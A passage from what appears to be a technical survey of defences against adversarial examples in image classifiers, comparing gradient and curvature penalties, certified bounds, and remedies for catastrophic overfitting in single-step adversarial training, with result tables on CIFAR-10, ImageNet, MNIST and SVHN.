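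Their gradient measurements are also evidence against saturation, which would have increased the largest gradient norms. In the networks trained for ℓ2 attacks, the largest gradient norm they found fell from 122 with ordinary training to 4.4 with λ = 0.1 and 1.3 with λ = 1. The estimated linearisation error at a distance of 0.5 fell from 1.80 to 0.08 and then 0.02. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 1 therefore made the loss closer to linear, as far as sampling can show, and also reduced the error under the combined attacks. Neither result is evidence that the stronger penalty caused more masking.

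### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, applied a gradient penalty to a Swin Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. They started from a normally trained network and trained it for 100 more epochs. The training images had ordinary alterations such as random erasing, but no adversarial ones. The training loss was

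$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_xL\|_1,$$

with ε = 4/255 and double backpropagation for the penalty. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty is therefore 1.5 times as strong as in the first-order formula $L+\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The adversarial training used three PGD steps at 4/255 and started from the same kind of pretrained network.

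| Training | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255. A training step with the penalty took 1.85 seconds, or 63% of the 2.94 seconds for adversarial training (rounded to 60% in the paper). An ordinary training step took 0.75 seconds. The smaller gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, because the comparison network was trained for a larger perturbation budget.

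At larger budgets, Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors used 100-step PGD instead of AutoAttack to save computation. The accuracy gap between the regularised and adversarially trained networks grew but stayed below ten points up to 32/255, and both networks' accuracy fell towards zero. This is weaker evidence than the AutoAttack results, since SOAR also appeared robust under cross-entropy PGD.

At 4/255, however, the checks for masking are thorough. The penalised network's accuracy fell only from 54% under 100-step PGD to 51.6% under AutoAttack, which includes the targeted margin attack that defeated SOAR. A publicly released, adversarially trained Swin Transformer of the same size had a slightly larger fall, from 59.3% under ten-step PGD to 56.2% under AutoAttack. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%. The penalised network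 kept 63.6% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network, so attacks using its own gradients were stronger, as expected when gradients are not masked.

Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and reducing the loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to its peak of 52.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 1.5 points. Over this narrow range, a stronger penalty improved robustness to strong attacks.

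The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from how the networks behave away from the original image. At unaltered validation images, the two robust networks had the same average gradient norm, 0.31 in ℓ2, and almost the same curvature. Along the path of a five-step PGD attack, the loss, slope and curvature all rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalised network is therefore slightly flatter at the input than nearby, but AutoAttack finds the resulting adversarial examples, so its gradients are not masked.

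Single-step adversarial training did worse in the same setting, even though, to first order, it is equivalent to a gradient penalty. After 57 epochs, a Swin Transformer trained with FGSM and random starts had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.8% under 100-step PGD, a collapse that never happened to the network with the gradient penalty.

### Why smooth activations help

Earlier gradient penalties had done poorly on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors attributed this to ReLU. They tested this explanation by replacing the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two similar functions that bend smoothly where ReLU has a corner. After three epochs of fine-tuning to restore accuracy, they trained each version for 50 epochs with the same settings. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

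| Activation | Penalty: unaltered images | Penalty: robust | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only one point with adversarial training.

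The difference arises because training has to differentiate the penalty. Suppose a single unit has output φ(x + b), where b is an adjustable weight. Its slope with respect to the input is φ′(x + b), and the derivative of that slope with respect to b is φ″(x + b). Suppose also that x + b is 0.1 and training could lower b by 0.2. With ReLU, the slope would drop from 1 to 0, but φ″ is zero at 0.1, so the derivative predicts no change. With GELU, the slope would drop from 0.58 to 0.42, and the derivative predicts this almost exactly. Training a ReLU network can still flatten the loss by shrinking weights, but the penalty's gradient doesn't capture the effect of switching units on or off.

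A smooth activation also makes the measured slope more informative, for the same reason that replacing ReLU with softplus helped Lee and Chandrakasan's attacks.

The ReLU network's low accuracy on unaltered images shows that its training failed, rather than that it hid its gradients. A penalty can work with ReLU, as it did in Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks. Their finite difference can detect a corner between its two points, but they also used an easier dataset and a different penalty strength, so we can't credit the finite difference alone. In the ImageNet experiments, even smooth networks failed if the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes or the initial learning rate was too high.

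The activation that works best with a penalty may differ from the one that works best with adversarial training. The largest second derivative is about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, far below the range of 4 to 10 that Yu and colleagues found best for adversarial training.

### A penalty on the gradient's direction

Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors also tried training the gradient to point in a particular direction without restricting its size. In robust networks, the input gradient is largest around the edges of objects, so they rewarded the network for aligning the gradient of a class's score with a map of the image's edges. This gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, well below the norm penalty's accuracy but far above zero. JARN also trained gradients to look like images, but its network had almost no robustness on CIFAR-10. The budgets and datasets differ, so the results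 aren't directly comparable.

The edge penalty no longer improved robustness after a small change that aligned only the gradient's absolute value with the edges. The network satisfied the changed penalty with gradients that had the right size in the right places, but whose signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated curvature from slope by dividing one by the other. Their normalised curvature is

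$$C(x)=\frac{\|H\|_2}{\|g\|_2+\epsilon_0},$$

where $\|H\|_2$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian and $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves C almost unchanged.

This ratio also detects saturation in the earlier logistic-regression example. The ratio there is $p\|w\|$, so multiplying the weights by ten raises it from 0.88 to 10, even though the gradient and curvature almost vanish.

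Srinivas and colleagues did not measure the ratio during training. They proved that a network's normalised curvature is limited by the curvature of its activation functions and by how much each layer can stretch its input, and then restricted both:

1. They replaced ReLU with centred softplus, $\tfrac1\beta\log\tfrac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2}$. A large β makes it almost a ReLU and a β near zero makes it almost the straight line x/2. The network learns β in each layer, and a penalty keeps it small.
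2. They rescaled the weights of each convolutional and fully connected layer so that the layer can't lengthen any change in its input.
3. They limited the stretching in batch normalisation and penalised that limit.

Because the restrictions depend only on the network's weights, a network can't satisfy them by being flat only at the training images.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. The attack was ℓ2 PGD, and the adversarial training used three steps at a budget of 0.1.

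| Training | Normalised curvature | Unaltered images | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Low curvature alone hardly helped, because the average gradient norm stayed as large as in the ordinary network. The gradient penalty gave most of the robustness, and adding low curvature gained another 4.6 points at a budget of 0.2. The gradient penalty also reduced normalised curvature more than CURE, a curvature penalty, and CURE reduced the gradient norm as much as the gradient penalty did, so in practice the two penalties produced very similar networks. The gradient penalty worked even though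 the activation was a softplus sharp enough to be almost a ReLU, so a smooth activation may matter mainly when the penalty has to be strong.

These budgets are small, at most 0.2 compared with the 0.5 that is common on CIFAR images, and the main comparison relied on PGD. The paper's theorem only limits how far the loss can rise, so it makes low curvature part of a sufficient condition for robustness, although the paper calls it necessary. The limit is also very loose for the trained networks. With the average slope and curvature of the best low-curvature network, it allows the loss to rise by about 32 at a distance of 0.1.

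Like Simon-Gabriel's group, Srinivas and colleagues found larger gradients on test images than on training images. Gradient and Hessian norms were both more than ten times larger, while normalised curvature was nearly the same. (The paper's formula divides the difference by the test value, which could not give such large ratios. They presumably divided by the training value.)

### What a certificate proves

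When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size, in a stated norm, alters the prediction, so it rules out every attack within that limit. Estimated bounds such as Finlay and Oberman's don't give this guarantee.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used limits on curvature to compute certificates. Let f be the correct class's lead over a wrong class, so the boundary between them is where f = 0. For any number η, consider

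$$\min_{x'}\;\tfrac12\|x'-x\|_2^2+\eta f(x').$$

The second term, ηf, is zero at every boundary point, so this minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point. Any η therefore gives a lower bound on that distance. Normally, the minimum is too hard to find because f curves in complicated ways. But suppose the eigenvalues of f's Hessian always lie between a negative number m and a positive number M. If η is between −1/M and −1/m, the upward curvature of the squared distance outweighs any downward curvature of ηf, so the whole expression is convex and an algorithm can reliably find its minimum. The certificate is the largest lower bound that any η in this range gives. If the minimising point for that η lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest boundary point.

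Lower curvature widens the allowed range of η, which permits stronger certificates. Singla and Feizi calculated an upper bound on the curvature from the network's weights and the largest first and second derivatives of its activation function, and used this bound as a training penalty. The method does not apply to deep ReLU networks because ReLU has no finite second derivative at its corner.

In MNIST networks with sigmoid activations, the penalty alone raised certified accuracy from 54% to 84% with two layers, from 0% to 88% with three, and from 0% to 90% with four, apparently at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The accuracies of 0% occurred because the curvature bound was too loose to prove anything, so attacks would not necessarily succeed on every image. Adding training on worst-case points, which the same theory helps to find, raised certified accuracy to between 93% and 96%.

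At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the combined method certified 69.8% of MNIST images for a network with two softplus layers, 57.8% with three layers and 53.2% with four. Two other certified training methods reached at most 45%. This radius covers changes of up to 0.056 in every pixel of a 28 by 28 image, so the certificates don't establish robustness at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 that researchers often use on MNIST. By default, the certificates also covered only the second most likely class, but a complete guarantee has to cover every wrong class.

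The curvature limit multiplies together the most that each successive layer can stretch its input, so it becomes looser as networks get deeper. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow, fully connected networks classify it poorly. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also addresses limiting the curvature of deep networks.

### How far penalties lag behind adversarial training

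On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors compared the gradient penalty with adversarial training on an 18-layer residual network. The gradient penalty gave 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% on unaltered images, while adversarial training gave 42.1% and 69.8%. Both networks lost about seven points between PGD and AutoAttack, which is further evidence that the penalty did not cause unusual masking. But the adversarial training was a weak baseline. It used only three steps, and the paper lists its training budget as 4. This presumably means 4/255, half the test budget, although the label may have been carried over from the ImageNet experiments.

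Newer single-step training reaches similar levels. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its method has 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on a larger CIFAR-10 network, and 79.8% on unaltered images. In 2019, a TRADES network already kept 49.5% under the strong targeted attack in the LLR paper. The CIFAR-10 network with the gradient penalty is therefore about ten points behind good adversarial training, though some of that gap comes from network size. On ImageNet at 4/255, a larger adversarially trained Swin Transformer had 59.6% under AutoAttack, eight points more than the penalised network.

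*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) presents a penalty designed to take less computation, which uses no input derivatives. At each layer, the method calculates how much the ReLU changed the layer's values and passes that difference through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. The penalty grows if adding a fraction of the result to the network's scores would change its prediction. This takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and on MNIST it matched three-step adversarial training for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm.

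It matched 40-step training only when the allowed change was at most 1.2% of the image's length, and fell behind when larger changes were allowed. Even an undefended network kept 88.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 7.5%, so no training method could add much robustness at 2%.

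## Can a linearity penalty prevent gradient masking?

Single-step adversarial training can cause gradient masking, and a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear within the perturbation budget can prevent it. The evidence is for one kind of masking, in which the loss curves between the training image and the end of the attacker's step. There is much less evidence about masking caused by saturation.

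### Why single-step training rewards a bent loss

Adversarial training is meant to lower the highest loss within the perturbation budget, but single-step training lowers the loss only where the single step lands. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that a flexible network can do this either by becoming robust, so that no allowed change causes a high loss, or by curving its loss surface so that the step lands somewhere harmless while more damaging points remain. Both solutions give a training loss near zero, so minimising it does not favour the robust one.

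Suppose the loss in the attack direction is $0.1+4t-4t^2$, with t = 1 at the edge of the budget. It starts at 0.1, rises to 1.1 halfway out and returns to 0.1 at the edge. The network misclassifies the image halfway out, but FGSM takes the full step, so the loss used in training is only 0.1.

In 2017, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reported this behaviour in an ImageNet Inception v3 network trained on single-step adversarial examples with budgets of up to 16/256. On 1,000 test images, a single-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also reduced the cosine between the two attack directions from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not become too flat to attack.

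Single-step adversarial examples made with this adversarially trained network's own gradients caused it to make 26.6% errors, while those made on an ordinary Inception v4 caused 36.3%. Its gradients also produced weaker examples against other networks. On Inception v4, these examples caused 31.1% errors, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had made the network more resistant to single-step attacks and had also weakened the attacks made with its gradients.

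### Catastrophic overfitting

The change can happen suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*, after comparing several versions of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
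| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

FGSM training from a random starting point took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for seven-step PGD, so it was attractive if it didn't collapse. Unlike ordinary overfitting, which hurts performance on new images, the collapse also affects the training images, so Wong and colleagues could detect it by running five steps of PGD on one training batch after each epoch.

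Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10. The collapse came around epoch 23 and took about one epoch. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within the budget around that image.

| Measurement on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
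|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Afterwards, the gradient at the image was almost perpendicular to the gradients at nearby points, so FGSM was using a gradient that contained almost no information about the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

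Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how this can happen in a tiny network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Trained at 10/255, the network collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine-grained noise. On an unaltered image, the ReLUs after this filter were mostly off, so the filter had little effect on the gradient. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The bending therefore came from ReLU corners close to the image, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace it to particular filters in deep networks.

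### GradAlign

GradAlign, the penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, rewards gradient alignment directly. They added it to FGSM training, so the full objective is

$$L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

where η is a random change within the ℓ∞ budget. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. In the one-dimensional example above, the slope changes sign halfway to the edge. If η is uniform between −1 and 1, a quarter of the random points lie beyond that change and each incurs a penalty of 2, so the average penalty is 0.5.

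The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 without early stopping, averaged over five runs. Training and testing used the same perturbation budget for each network.

| Training | 8/255: unaltered | 8/255: PGD | 16/255: unaltered | 16/255: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random point | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
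| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

For perturbations up to 6/255, all the methods performed about equally well, so there was no collapse for the penalty to prevent. FGSM training from a random starting point worked up to 9/255, but its accuracy under attack fell to 0% at 10/255. With GradAlign, training did not collapse even at 32/255, though accuracy on unaltered images was only 23% at that size.

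GradAlign made FGSM training about three times slower because it needs double backpropagation. At 8/255, two-step PGD without the penalty was slightly more robust than FGSM with GradAlign, and it needs only three backward passes per batch, compared with two for plain FGSM. The penalty is therefore most useful at larger budgets, where two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs. At 16/255, adding GradAlign to two-step PGD raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to 29.8%.

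To check for masking, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack. At 8/255, it lowered the GradAlign network's accuracy by about 3 points, from 47.6% to 44.5%, and lowered the accuracy of the network trained with FGSM from a random point by 2.3 points. At 16/255, the GradAlign network's accuracy fell by 8.3 points, from 28.9% to 20.6%. Ten-step PGD training may have a similar gap at 16/255, where its accuracy was 33.2% under PGD in this experiment and 24.8% under AutoAttack in a later one with separately trained networks.

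### Aligning gradients is different from shrinking them

The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients, so a network can't lower the GradAlign penalty by making its gradients smaller. CURE, which penalises the squared difference between two gradients, does allow this. For gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$,

$$\|g_1-g_2\|_2^2=\|g_1\|_2^2+\|g_2\|_2^2-2\,\|g_1\|_2\|g_2\|_2\cos(g_1,g_2).$$

The next table compares the penalties for several pairs of gradients, one at the image and one nearby.

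| Lengths of the two gradients | Angle | Squared gradient norm at the image | CURE | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 60° | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 60° | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 0° | 0.01 | 98 | 0 |

In the second row, the gradients are ten times smaller than in the first but still point in different directions, and only the GradAlign penalty is unchanged. In the last row, the loss becomes a hundred times steeper a short distance away. GradAlign does not penalise this, because FGSM still moves in the right direction. Training on the FGSM example is then supposed to lower the high loss there.

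GradAlign can't make a network robust without FGSM training. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined it with ordinary training instead, robustness did not improve significantly. A network whose loss is linear but steep has perfectly aligned gradients and is still very vulnerable. But LLR's linearity measure can be enough by itself, as Qin and colleagues argued, because for cross-entropy it also limits how steep the loss can be.

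Saturation doesn't help a network satisfy GradAlign either, at least with two classes. In that case, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the correct class's lead multiplied by a negative number that depends on confidence. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the gradient's length at each point but not its direction, so the cosine between gradients stays the same. With more classes, the direction can change somewhat, because greater confidence gives the closest competing class more weight. If the gradients round to exactly zero, the cosine is undefined. GradAlign therefore neither discourages saturation nor rewards it the way a gradient-norm penalty can.

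Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM training with each of the three penalties and chose the best λ for each by grid search. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Penalty added to FGSM training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 gradient norm | 46.7% ± 1.3 | 13.6% ± 11.2 |
| CURE | 47.3% ± 0.2 | 25.4% ± 0.3 |
| GradAlign | 47.6% ± 0.2 | 28.9% ± 0.7 |

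At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse, with only small differences between them. At 16/255, the gradient-norm penalty was unreliable, while CURE and GradAlign were stable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's advantage to its insensitivity to gradient size, which is plausible. The penalties also measure the second gradient at different points, but this is a less likely explanation because GradAlign worked about equally well when they replaced its random point with the FGSM point.

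### ELLE measures linearity without input gradients

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoided double backpropagation with a penalty called ELLE that uses only values of the loss. Each training step works like this:

1. Make an FGSM example in the usual way.
2. Draw two random points a and b within the budget around the image.
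3. Choose a random point between them, $c=(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$, with α between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the squared error of a straight line drawn between the losses at a and b,

$$E=\big(L(c)-(1-\alpha)L(a)-\alpha L(b)\big)^2 .$$

5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the FGSM example plus λE.

If the loss is linear within the budget, E is zero. If the loss has constant curvature κ along the line from a to b, which has length r, the error before squaring has size $\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)\kappa r^2$. ELLE therefore penalises curvature measured over a substantial distance. It can detect corners in a ReLU network if they lie between the sampled points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, from 2022, also used the error of a linear approximation to derive a penalty against the collapse.

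The error can also be used to detect collapse. In an FGSM run without the penalty, it jumped when the collapse happened. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used this in an adaptive version, ELLE-A, which starts with λ at zero. λ jumps to its maximum whenever the error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and otherwise decays.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

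| Training | 8/255: unaltered | 8/255: AutoAttack | 16/255: unaltered | 16/255: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 75.0% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% |
| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 17.5% |
| ELLE | 80.1% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

ELLE took less than half as long to train as the other linearity penalties and was about as robust. At the larger budget, 16/255, it was also far more accurate on unaltered images. This comparison may be unfair to GradAlign, whose accuracy on those images varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and was well below the 58.5% its designers reported. None of the penalties came close to ten-step PGD at this budget.

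ELLE lacks GradAlign's protection against saturation because ELLE's error depends on the size of the loss. Take a two-class network whose correct class leads by 3 points at a, 2 at the midpoint and 1 at b. The error before squaring is 0.054. Multiplying the scores by ten doesn't move the decision boundary, but it reduces the error to 0.00002. The AutoAttack results suggest that this was not a serious problem in practice, perhaps because ELLE also trains on FGSM examples.

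### Noise can replace the penalty

FGSM training can also avoid the collapse without a linearity penalty. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposed N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise than earlier methods, usually up to 2ε per value, and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image. Earlier methods moved the result back if it fell outside the budget, which cancelled part of the FGSM step. N-FGSM leaves it there.

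On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy under PGD in a third of the training time. Its loss surface at the end of training was also about as smooth as GradAlign's, although its training objective has no smoothness term. De Jorge and colleagues relate this to Bishop's result that training with noise acts like a penalty on derivatives, but that result requires noise smaller than the 16/255 per value used in N-FGSM.

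Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% from a random start. Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples in which every value had moved by exactly ε up or down, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

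N-FGSM is evidence that perturbation length is not the whole explanation. Its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's if the noise is unrelated to the signs of the gradient, yet training stays stable. The amount of noise relative to the step matters. At ε = 8/255 with noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third explanation, that random starts help a network recover after it begins to collapse. FGSM training without random starts also produced a robust network when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

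Noise may only delay the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start moved it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported that N-FGSM collapses with large perturbation budgets or long training. Adding ELLE to N-FGSM at 12/255 raised their accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.2% to 26.4%. De Jorge and colleagues had seen no collapse in their own long runs, but they needed more noise or smaller steps in some of their hardest settings.

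Results near the point of collapse are also hard to reproduce. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM from a random point collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 16.5% for FGSM from a random point and 0.08% for plain FGSM.

### What happens when the penalty is too strong

With GradAlign, masking resulted from too weak a penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied the penalty weight λ on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. With small values, some or all runs collapsed. The best value was 2, and values from 0.25 to 4 all kept accuracy under PGD at 26% or higher. Above that range, robust accuracy slowly declined, which they attributed to over-regularisation.

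If masking had returned, accuracy under PGD would normally have stayed high or risen while stronger attacks succeeded, unlike what was observed. But AutoAttack results were reported only for the chosen settings, so a small amount of masking at high λ remains possible.

A more extreme failure appeared on SVHN. De Jorge and colleagues tried to tune GradAlign for a wide ResNet at budgets of 6/255 and above by increasing the penalty and reducing the step size, but in every setting some or all runs produced a network that gave nearly every image the same label. These networks were useless rather than masked, like the over-regularised ones that Ross and Doshi-Velez saw. De Jorge and colleagues found no good setting, but they don't claim that GradAlign can't work there.

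The ELLE results at 8/255 show a milder drawback. Keeping λ constant gave 42.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while raising it only when the loss began to curve gave 44.3%. At 16/255, the adaptive version had no advantage.

### Newer explanations of the collapse

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports the idea that the loss bends before the collapse. It examined training examples on which the single attack step *lowers* the loss. This can happen only if the loss bends, since the step follows the gradient uphill. A few such examples were present before the collapse, and penalising them prevented the collapse.

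Two other recent papers describe the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in the image. If the FGSM perturbation itself becomes a trigger, a collapsed network could classify FGSM examples well and still fail under PGD. Both accounts concern what the network learns, so they are compatible with the curvature account, which explains why the single-step attack stops working.

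It is less clear that a linearity penalty is *needed*. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concluded from a simple network that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* prevented it at 8/255 without noise or a linearity penalty, by adapting the norm that limits the training attack. This required only 2% more computation than FGSM training. With a noisy start and a consistency term, the method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best single-step methods in the same benchmark.
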